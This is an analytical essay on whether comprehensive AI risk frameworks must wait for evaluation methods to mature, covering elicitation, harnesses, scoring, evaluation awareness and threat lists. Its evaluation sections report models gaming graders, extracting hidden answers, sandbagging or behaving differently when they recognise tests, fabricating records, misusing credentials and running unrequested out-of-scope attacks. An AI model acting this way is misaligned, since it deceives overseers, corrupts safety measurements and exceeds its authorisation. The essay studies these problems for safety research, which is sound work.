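# Whether comprehensive AI risk frameworks can be designed before evaluation methods mature

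## What a risk framework contains, and the claim that it must wait

An AI risk framework is a document that names threats from AI systems, sets limits, and specifies how to test whether a system has reached a limit and what happens if it has. Most frameworks in use come from the companies that build the most capable systems, under titles such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" or "frontier safety framework". The first appeared in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published theirs, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

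According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, most of these frameworks deal with a short list of dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and highly autonomous AI systems. Other harms, such as unlawful surveillance, get less attention. A comprehensive framework would cover every category of threat and include a usable test and response for each.

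Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but they are gaining legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites two laws. Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires a framework meeting set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Because of these duties, it matters whether anyone can write a comprehensive framework now or must wait until the tests improve.

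### The five parts

The usual checklist comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and that went by the name ARC Evals at the time. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five components:

- Limits: the observations about dangerous capabilities that would show it is unsafe, or may well be unsafe, to go on making the system more capable.
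- Protections: the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risk at the present level of capability.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response: what the developer does if capabilities pass a limit and protections cannot catch up quickly, up to and including a pause in development.
- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it keeps its commitments, how outsiders can verify and criticise this, and how it avoids changing the document in haste or in secret.

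Biological weapons, one of METR's examples, show how the parts of a framework fit together. The threat is that a model guides an untrained person through laboratory work that today takes an expert. A framework turns this into a capability threshold, such as the model being able to meaningfully help a novice create and deploy such a weapon. To find out whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer might run an uplift study, which compares how a group using the model and a group using only the internet perform on relevant tasks. METR names two safeguards that become compulsory if the model makes a real difference. Users, including the company's own staff, must be unable to get this help from the model, and security must be strong enough that nobody can steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. If the developer cannot prevent the misuse, it does not deploy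 the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it protects them as well as it can and builds no further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

This chain requires tests of the model at two points. The uplift study shows whether the model has reached the threshold, and a further test has to show that the refusals and filters hold against a determined user. The chain also requires someone to decide how much help counts as "meaningful" and someone with the authority to stop a release, neither of which involves testing the model.

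### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. It can test capability, which is what the system can do, or propensity, which is what it tends to do. The blog post *evals narrow and wide* (2025) describes the difference as one between what a model can do under ideal prompting and how likely it is to do those things unprompted.

The threat determines which of them matters. In the biological example, a human supplies the bad intention, so the developer mainly needs to know whether the model can help. If the worry is that a model will deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer, the developer needs to know both whether the model can do this and how it behaves when nobody has asked it to misbehave. A framework that covered both kinds of threat would need both kinds of test.

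An evaluation methodology is the set of shared methods that justify drawing a conclusion about risk from a test result. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reduces the requirements for such a methodology to two in its call to action *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024): the test must measure the right quantity, and the result must be trustworthy. Apollo judged in January 2024 that evaluations were still more an art than a science.

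### The claim

*Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3*, a personal blog post online by May 2026, briefly argues that frameworks must wait for evaluations. The blogger was partway through a technical AI safety course run by BlueDot, a training organisation. Unit 3 of the course is subtitled "Evaluations: AI can, but will it?", and its reading list begins with Apollo's essay. In two live discussions, participants compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, using METR's five parts as a rubric. The blogger had the impression that each framework was weakest where the evaluation methodology it relied on was least mature. On this view, frameworks are "downstream" of evaluations and inherit their gaps.

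From this the author concludes that an ideal framework "cannot be designed top down by smart people in a room", that is, by experts who write the whole framework first and fit tests to it afterwards. In the author's view, the methodology must mature before a framework that covers every threat is possible.

This post is by one practitioner and grew out of a course discussion. It includes no scores for the four frameworks and does not identify the weakest part of each. But Apollo holds a similar view, that a field with only informal agreement on its methods cannot yet support comprehensive laws.

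How long the wait would be depends on what "mature" means, and the post sets a high bar. It compares AI evaluation to cryptography, which had plenty of techniques in the early 1980s but no agreed definition of a sound technique until around 1985. The counterpart for AI would be a proof that, under stated conditions, an adversary can fool an evaluation with at most some small probability ε. Apollo Research takes aviation after about 1960 as its model and sets a lower bar of formal standards, agreed practices and statistical estimates of confidence. A field could meet Apollo's standard for decades without proving the kind of theorem the post requires.

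### The argument in steps

The post runs its reasoning together in a few sentences. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it comes to this:

1. Each decision that a framework prescribes rests on the result of a test.
2. The methods behind these tests are immature.
3. A complete framework needs a sound test for every threat.
4. Therefore a complete framework must wait until the methods mature.

The premise that tests are immature is the least controversial of the three. METR conceded it in the same 2023 post that urged developers to adopt such frameworks. It wrote that the science of evaluating AI for catastrophic risks was "very new" and that nobody could be sure of building measures that catch early warnings without constant false alarms.

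Bengio and colleagues write that consequential decisions about releasing models "partially rely" on evaluations, which is more accurate than saying that each decision rests on a test. In METR's list, evaluation consists of tests, and the limits and protections need tests to put them into operation, but accountability does not. A company can appoint someone with the power to stop a release, or let an outside auditor read its records, without knowing how well its biology tests work.

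Stelling and colleagues' scores for the twelve published frameworks offer a way to check the blogger's starting observation, that frameworks are weak where evaluation is weak. They used 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. For each heading they calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve. Risk analysis and evaluation scored lowest, at 39%, and governance highest, at 75%. So far this supports the blogger. Even the best practice in risk analysis and evaluation is poor, and Stelling and colleagues themselves suggest this is because the methods are still being developed.

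The typical company, by contrast, scored about the same in both areas, with a median of 17% for risk analysis and evaluation and 20% for governance. If immature tests were the main thing holding frameworks back, the typical company should score much higher in governance, where it can copy long-standing practices from banks and airlines. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, which better evaluation methods would not change. The scores have limits, since they measure written commitments rather than conduct, involve judgement, and use four headings that do not line up with METR's five parts. They are still much stronger evidence than an impression from a seminar, and they suggest that immature testing explains why the best frameworks are not better, while much of what is wrong with the ordinary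 ones has some other cause.

The argument for waiting also needs the premise that evaluation methods will mature without help from frameworks. If tests are immature, and a complete framework requires a sound test for every threat, it follows only that nobody can write a complete framework today. The author never defends the further premise, and even counts demand from regulators among three developments that could make the methods mature.

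A second difficulty is that mature methods would not necessarily make a framework complete, although the post treats them as if they would. Better methods make the existing entries on a list of threats more reliable, but they do not show that the list is complete. Researchers could have an excellent test for every danger they know of and still lack one for a danger that no one has thought of.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

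People who agree that "frameworks must wait" may be agreeing to quite different things. The conclusion comes in at least three strengths:

- No useful framework is possible yet.
- No complete framework is possible yet.
- Each part of a framework is only as firm as the test beneath it.

Partial standards are requirements that cover some threats or some steps of risk management and deliberately leave the rest open. They conflict only with the claim that no useful framework is possible. Someone who drafts a partial standard has already accepted that a complete one is out of reach for now. The point about firmness is, if anything, advice to that person to write strict rules where the tests are good and looser or more cautious ones where they are poor.

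The post supports the two weaker readings. Its references to an "ideal" framework and to coverage of every threat concern completeness, and its remark about inherited gaps concerns firmness. It also counts it as progress that the four companies have converged on a small shared vocabulary of thresholds, mitigations, deployment gates and accountability mechanisms, so it does not treat present frameworks as useless. Still, the phrase "has to wait" invites the stronger reading, and a company that wants no obligations could easily cite it.

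METR's own account contains the best material for defending the claim that no useful framework is possible. METR notes in a parenthesis that the case for gating development on tests holds only if the evaluations are accurate enough. A test that misses a dangerous capability lets a dangerous system through and makes it look safe, so everyone may relax at the wrong moment. A defender of the claim would have to show that this false comfort does more harm than the rest of the framework prevents. METR judged that it does less. It expected that drafting a framework would force a developer to decide which capabilities its protections could not handle, and therefore which tests it most needed to run. It also expected outsiders to compare the early versions and find their faults. It presented the exercise as a first step and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

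METR and the blogger thus start from the same admission about the tests but give different advice because they are discussing different documents. METR recommended adopting an imperfect framework and revising it, which is compatible with the blogger's claim that no one can write an ideal one.

Policymakers still face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early on weak evidence may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. If the strong claim were true, there would be no dilemma, because acting early would have no benefit. The two weaker claims do not remove the dilemma, and they bear on what an early rule should contain. In Apollo's comparison with aviation, lawmakers acted early without writing a complete code. By Apollo's chronology, the United States passed the Air Commerce Act in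 1926, early in the decades when the industry was still settling its basic standards, and detailed rules with statistical backing came only after about 1960.

A weak test can still support a firm rule, because the rule can specify what happens when the test is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

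### The author's second attempt

By June 2026 the same author had returned to the subject in *To Be or to Game*, this time disclosing a professional stake in it. The author was an expert on AI risk management frameworks at the United Nations Joint Staff Pension Fund and had a related proposal forthcoming. The post recommends working top-down and bottom-up at the same time until the two efforts meet.

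The bottom half is a search for axioms. It would define what a property is, what it means to evaluate one, and how evaluations combine, starting in the simplest computational settings, such as bits and binary circuits, and building upwards. The top half is a form of governance in tiers, and the tiers concern deception. In the lowest tier a model may mislead its evaluators through its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that it writes out before an answer, so the developer constrains and monitors that reasoning. In the next tier the model observes its own chain of thought and manipulates it, so the developer has to locate this mechanism and constrain it there. The author does not know whether a last tier exists. The hope is for a guarantee of the form

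Pr(harm | constraints) ≤ negl(n)

where n grows with the resources that go into monitoring and enforcement. In cryptography "negl" stands for a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n, which is a very steep fall. Cryptographers usually get it by assuming that some specific mathematical problem is hard to compute. The author names no such assumption for AI systems and admits that the statement is not yet rigorous, so for now it describes an ambition.

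The author still holds that frameworks are downstream of evaluations, and says this observation anchors the new analysis, but no longer advises waiting. The earlier post had already weakened that advice by asking why anyone should wait for a formal specification and suggesting that AI models might draft one. Now the author writes that every evaluation creates a need for new ones and that the field "will never finish", yet that work can begin at once. If so, a complete framework is unattainable, and holding off until the methods are complete means waiting indefinitely. The author also brings back top-down work, now as a process that governs the problem while it grows rather than a finished document that covers everything. This is close to what METR had proposed in 2023.

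The revised position is easier to defend, but its accompanying scheme is narrower than the frameworks under discussion. The scheme's tiers deal with models that deceive their evaluators. A model can help a novice culture a pathogen on request without deceiving anyone, and to catch that case a developer still needs a threshold for biological capability and a test of whether a model has reached it.

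## What AI evaluations can and cannot yet establish

Almost everyone who works on AI evaluation agrees that its methods are immature, but someone drafting a framework needs to know which methods are immature, and for which threats. No test measures risk directly. A developer chooses a task to represent the danger, tries to draw out the model's full ability at it, scores the attempts, and infers from the score what the model would do in real use, and each of these steps can go wrong in a different way.

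Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading evaluation reports with two questions she learned as a biochemist: what did the experiment measure, and which claims does that support? Tests best support claims that a model can do something, but frameworks most often need evidence that it cannot. If a model fails a dangerous task in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities, but not upper bounds.

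A model's test score depends on the method testers use to draw out its ability. Its true ability is the highest score that any method could produce, so the best score testers obtain is only a lower bound. A lower bound is enough to justify adding safeguards when a model passes a test for a dangerous ability, but a developer who releases a model without those safeguards because it scored below a threshold needs an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart think that no amount of effort within the current approach will supply one, although they accept that evaluators who work hard enough can assess certain risks of misuse.

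### Choosing the task

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Batalis illustrates it with a question about the capital of Laos. Someone who cannot recall the answer may still pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome, so the open-ended and multiple-choice versions test different kinds of knowledge. In biology, a model that can spot errors that testers have planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help a user whose experiment has failed. The two abilities probably overlap, but testing the first does not directly measure the second.

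Tests of propensity have the same problem. Many count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes Anthropic's objection that a model that refused every question about suicide would get an excellent score but leave the people who most needed an answer without one. The refusal rate is easy to count, but it measures caution, which is only sometimes the same as safety.

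Two tests of a similar tendency ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in opposite orders. OpenAI built the first test after its models, while working on a cybersecurity test, tried to get at information about the test itself. It measures whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and Astra in 0%. The second test was a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for the attack and its targets were out of scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to the technology news site TNW in *GPT-6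 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

Both results can be correct. A model needs both skill and inclination to complete an attack, so a weaker model may score low in the institute's simulation because it tries and fails. The tests also put the models in different situations. But if a framework had a rule about models that "exceed their authorised scope", its drafters' choice of test would determine which of these models was judged worse.

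### Drawing out the ability

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's full ability. In 2024, testers worried mainly about the wording of the prompt. Apollo Research cited a finding that small changes in prompt formatting could change some open-source models' accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Much of the variation now comes from the harness, the software that presents the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and determines what information the model has from earlier steps.

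ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of abstract turn-based games, gives the clearest example of how much a score can depend on the way a model is run. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Humans can solve every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model, published on the same day. In the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra's best score was 62.7%. In the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, it reached 99.9%. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

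The harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. Extra reasoning did not always help. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and 17.5% with low effort. A tester who tried only the low setting there would have badly underestimated the model.

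ARC Prize defends using both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its own developer designed for it. A framework concerned with catastrophic misuse should use the score from the best available set-up, since an attacker has no reason to accept a worse one. Comparing scores across the two harnesses can mislead. Astra's 99.9% circulated widely beside a 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its launch coverage made the comparison without mentioning that the harnesses differed.

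OpenAI had met the problem before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when researchers let it retain its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with the new settings. If a threshold had been set between the two scores, the settings would have determined whether the model crossed it.

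Here the developer wanted a high score and looked for the missing ability. A developer has less incentive to look when a high score on a dangerous task would bring new obligations. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, an online critique of reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, accuses the companies of doing too little to elicit their models' abilities, and so underestimating them, and of publishing too little for outsiders to tell how large the error is. A framework can at least require developers to disclose the harness, the settings and the number of attempts, so that outsiders can judge how hard the testers tried.

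### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test can spoil a capability test by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, or a propensity test by acting differently from how it would in ordinary use. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has seen its models recognise evaluations in some scenarios and change their behaviour. Anthropic also thinks they may do this more consistently than its researchers can detect, because its methods for measuring awareness are imperfect.

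Few measurements compare how a model behaves in tests with how it behaves in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares how often models respected warnings in evaluation cases and in comparable cases from production, where models do real work for users. Models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test and its purpose, respected warnings more often in production than in the tests. This surprised OpenAI, since the usual fear is that models behave well only when someone is watching. Its experiments suggest that models' guesses about what is being tested explain part of the gap.

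The same study found that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for ranking models even where it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour for a particular one. A framework could reasonably use such a test to require that a new model behave no worse than the last. It could not use the test to enforce a release threshold of, say, one violation in a thousand, because OpenAI reports the direction of the gap but not its size.

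Awareness of being tested also makes good results hard to interpret. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found cheating and concealment, but took some comfort from how open they were, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught such behaviour, it would probably catch worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to avoid detection. By that reasoning, Astra's 0% in OpenAI's scope test could mean either that the model behaves better or that it recognised the test.

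OpenAI is trying to make its tests harder for models to recognise. It takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them from the same point. When a task involves tools, another model simulates their replies, but inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the simulation. OpenAI also gives "auditor" agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost ones. But an environment that one generation of models believes is real may look obviously artificial to the next, so a test of propensity can get worse even if it stays the same.

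### Scoring the attempts

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule. METR summarises a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half of the time. To estimate this, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another case, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it.

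METR's three ways of treating these attempts give very different results:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks from which METR learns most about a strong model, which is why the interval grows so wide. Counting them as failures gives 11.3 hours, which is closer to a lower bound than to a best estimate because a model that took a shortcut may also have been able to do the task without it. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust.

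Although the intended measurement failed, METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This weakens the premise that every decision in a framework rests on the result of a test designed for it. However, the substitute evidence came partly from the company under evaluation, and METR warns the public not to treat the exercise as robust oversight, since OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

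Where no program can check an answer, developers increasingly use another AI model as the judge. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports Anthropic's finding that such judges can miss harmful information, prefer longer answers and favour models from their own developer. A judge may also pass a dangerous answer because it opens with a warning. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a benchmark of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced human researchers in 60% of cases. Judging research is harder than spotting a recipe for poison, so this figure probably understates how well AI judges do at routine grading, but it is still a reason to check them against people before relying on them.

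Even when scoring is undisputed, a limited number of tasks leaves a wide margin of error. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR could still judge the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, because uncertainty of this size matters mainly when a framework's limit falls inside the range. If the limit had been four hours, for example, the point estimate would have been well below it, but the top of the range would have been almost two hours above it.

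### Tests that models have outgrown

A test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top. The scores still work as lower bounds, but a framework can no longer use the test to show that a model falls short of a dangerous level. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so a stronger model could barely score higher. METR's figure of over 270 hours is also only a lower bound, because tasks that take people a day at most cannot distinguish a model that handles two weeks of work from one that handles two months.

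Near the top of the scale, errors in the test also start to dominate the results. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, asks models to fix real software faults and then runs test cases to check whether the fixes work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that its models often failed, 27.6% of the set. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed test cases that rejected correct solutions, and frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

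These percentages imply that at least 82 of 500 problems, or about one in six, could have a right answer marked wrong. A flawless programmer who had never seen the benchmark might therefore score no more than about 84%, while a weaker model that had memorised some solutions could score higher. The flaws mattered little while models failed most of the problems because they couldn't solve them, but became serious once they caused most of the remaining failures. This happened around the time small differences between the best models began to attract the most attention.

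### Where tests work better

These problems are much smaller for some threats. Cyberattacks are the best case, because a computer can check whether the model gained control of the machine. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of apprentice-level ones when the American and British institutes jointly tested it in 2024. Those figures are old as a measure of AI, but they are easier to interpret than the biology results from the same exercise. In biology, the model did worse than human experts on research questions, but beat them in some instances when it had bioinformatics tools. Neither result settles whether it could help someone make a weapon, which depends on what that person then manages to do in a laboratory.

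The UK institute's simulated network attacks extend the same approach from single puzzles to whole operations. The model has to work through a network towards a fixed goal, so testers can count successful runs without a judge and use repeated runs to calculate a success rate with a margin of error. Evaluation awareness also matters less, because a model can't complete an attack without the ability to do so, although it could still hide that ability. Cheating is easier to interpret here than in METR's coding tasks, since finding an unintended way in is part of what hackers do.

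Even a completed attack is limited evidence, because a simulation may lack the defenders who could notice and respond to an intruder in a real network. A failed run does not set an upper bound on a model's ability. The disagreement between the institute and OpenAI over Astra shows that a clear success criterion does not settle how to interpret a result about a model's tendencies. Cyber testing is best at showing that a model has a dangerous skill, which is enough to justify a rule requiring safeguards once a model has one.

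Evaluations of other threats have different weaknesses. Software can check much of the work in automated AI research, as it can in hacking, but the tasks that matter take weeks or months, and even the longest tasks in METR's suite are much shorter. In biology, the weakness is the choice of task, because testers mostly measure what a model knows and have to infer how that knowledge would affect a person's practical work. Harmful conversations are easier to reproduce because a simulated chat is close to a real one, but experts have to define a good answer.

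Loss of control is the hardest risk to evaluate because the danger lies in how a model behaves when it detects no monitoring, and testers have to monitor it to find out. Barnett and Thiergart say that current evaluations cannot robustly assess risks from autonomous AI. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on loss of control, said it was very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that each step from a model to a system and then to many interacting agents adds sources of variation.

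Evaluation methods are therefore far less mature for some threats than for others. A drafter who ignored this difference would write cyber rules looser than the evidence justifies, or loss-of-control rules more precise than any test can support.

### Maturity as good practice

Apollo's 2024 call for a science of evals gives the practical standard of maturity. In a mature field, evaluators could say exactly what a test measures and how widely experts agree on that, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether its results hold up in a rerun or under changed conditions, and whether they predict how future systems will behave.

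Since then evaluators have adopted some of the habits that Apollo wanted. METR publishes confidence intervals and shows how its results change with the scoring rule. ARC Prize labels the harness behind each score. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), published in November, gathers many such habits into recommendations for tests of propensity. Testers should:

- State the question before they run the test, and settle whether they want to observe a behaviour or find out whether some intervention changed it.
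- Have measurement specialists work with experts in the subject, such as biologists or psychologists.
- Simulate whole conversations, with an AI model playing the user, and fail the model if it responds badly at any point.
- Count needless refusals as well as harmful help.
- Use new and varied questions, in case the model saw the old ones in training.
- Check AI judges against human experts.
- Report the statistical uncertainty and enough of the set-up for others to repeat the test.

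The advice about whole conversations includes an example in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, then gradually moves, question by question, to preparing a romance scam. Each message looks harmless alone, so a test of single prompts would miss the problem.

To make testing itself safer after incidents of its own, Anthropic also paused many evaluations that give models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that still need a connection.

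Outside evaluators have also gained better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. This addresses a limit METR had described in June: no test before release can show whether training has made a model better behaved or merely better at evading its monitors, because evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

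Other problems have barely improved. In 2023 Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* warned that many evaluation suites were poor indicators of capability or safety. Apollo cited Anthropic's observation that changing the brackets around answer options could shift accuracy by about five percentage points. In November 2026 Anthropic still warned that rearranging the answers can change results. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the measurement science of AI safety "relatively immature". NPR found that outside evaluators have no uniform set of rules.

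This puts the field in the middle stage of Apollo's scheme, where practitioners share informal norms but have not turned them into formal standards. Cyber testing is probably further along and loss-of-control testing further behind. More evaluators could adopt Anthropic's recommendations now, as none of them requires a scientific breakthrough.

### Maturity as proof

Written out, the formal standard that *Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3* borrows from cryptography would say that for every adversary A in a stated class,

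Pr(the test passes the model, and the model is unsafe) ≤ ε

where A may influence the model, the inputs or both. To prove this, someone first has to define the adversary. It could be a user who hunts for the one prompt that defeats the safeguards, a developer who trains the model to pass, or the model itself. The proof would also need a precise definition of "unsafe" and a set of stated assumptions, such as a limit on the adversary's computing power.

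Ordinary statistics can support a weaker claim. Apollo asked whether an evaluation could one day support a statement such as "the bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use". Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no bad outcome. If the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To support Apollo's statement, they would need roughly 30,000 trials with no bad outcome, which is feasible for short conversations but expensive for long tasks.

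The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use. A malicious user does not choose prompts at random, so the result covers accidents better than attacks. And if the model can tell tests from real use, the trials are a sample of the wrong thing. Let δ be the largest difference that any procedure available to the model, or to whoever judges its output, could detect between test inputs and real ones. It runs from 0, when nothing can tell them apart, to 1, when something always can. For a model that does not change between testing and use,

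Pr(harm in use) ≤ Pr(harm in tests) + δ

because a larger gap in harm would itself be a way of telling the two apart. With 30,000 clean trials and a δ of 0.2, the guarantee is that harm occurs in no more than about 20% of real cases, and a million further trials would hardly improve it.

For some image classifiers, researchers can prove that an attacker who changes a picture by less than a stated amount cannot alter its label. This is possible because both the attacker's powers and the meaning of failure can be defined mathematically. No comparable proof appears to exist for the dangerous capabilities or tendencies of a general-purpose model, where "help with a weapon" has no such definition and an attacker can type anything.

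If the adversary is the model itself, supplying the missing definition would not be enough. For the bound to be useful, testers would have to show that δ is small, which means establishing an upper limit on the model's ability to recognise a test. But tests of a capability, including this one, establish only a minimum. Catching a model recognising an evaluation gives researchers a minimum value for δ, but catching nothing doesn't show that δ is small, because the model may have noticed and given no sign.

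## Whether the list of threats can be completed in advance

The argument for waiting requires a sound test for every threat, but it leaves open where the list of threats comes from and how anyone would know it was complete.

The main ways to compile a list of threats are to review the literature, ask experts, reason through how harm might come about, and collect reports of past harm. A literature review can find only dangers that somebody has published. Experts can add unpublished ones, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 specialists, that few people know both a field such as biosecurity and the way AI is developing. Experts also struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

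Companies favour threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two ways to do it. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what an AI model could contribute, or start from something a model can do and work forward to the harm. Either way, they map the steps in between, and testers use the map to decide which abilities to measure. The Forum allows for accidents, but it defines the method as anticipating how "threat actors" might use AI. An analyst who begins by imagining a terrorist or a criminal will easily overlook harm that no human intended.

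Incident data can reveal dangers that nobody imagined. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes one list that researchers built from 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI, and another built from 135 incidents with chatbots. Such lists cannot include a catastrophe that has yet to happen. They also have the same gaps as the reports they draw on. Participants in the workshop worried that developers publicise successes and leave out failures, and Jackson and colleagues add that the usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI played a part.

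### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most ambitious attempt to combine existing lists is the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 777 risks from 43 published classifications for the first version.

The researchers searched one large academic database and seven preprint servers, followed citations in both directions and asked experts for suggestions, which produced 17,288 records. Software that learns from reviewers' decisions chose which abstracts to show them next, and they stopped after 7,945, when they seemed unlikely to find more relevant documents. They then tried to sort every risk using the existing classification that fit best, changing its categories wherever it failed until it worked. The final classification has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 23 subdomains.

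None of the 43 documents covered all 23 subdomains. The average document covered 34% of them, which the paper reports as 7 subdomains, though the figure was probably closer to 8 before rounding. The broadest covered 16, or 70%. These documents classify risks, and few set limits or prescribe responses, so the 34% doesn't measure the safety policies of companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

The current version of *The AI risk repository*, now a peer-reviewed article (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), is much larger, with 1,725 risks from 74 documents. It now has 24 subdomains. The average document covers 8 of them, still about a third, and the fullest covers 20, or 83%.

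The number of risks has more than doubled while the number of subdomains has risen by one, which might suggest that the broad categories are nearly complete. New classifications also seem to be getting rarer. Experts recommended 44 further documents up to March 2025, and 22 qualified. They recommended another 78 over the rest of that year, and only 9 qualified.

But the categories are broad enough to fit almost any danger. A single subdomain holds cyberattacks, biological weapons and lethal autonomous weapons, which need entirely different tests. A new danger could fit into it even if no one had foreseen it or knew how to test for it. The only subdomain added since the 2024 version is multi-agent risk, meaning harm that arises when AI systems interact with each other. Only 7% of the documents in the current version mention it.

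The percentages also measure coverage against what somebody has already listed, so leaving out a risk that appears in none of the 74 documents does not lower anyone's score. Even published risks can be missed. During screening, the software scheduled one paper to appear several thousand records later, after the reviewers would have stopped. They noticed only because they already knew the paper was important, and they switched to a different model to see whether it would appear. They could not run the same check for papers they had never heard of.

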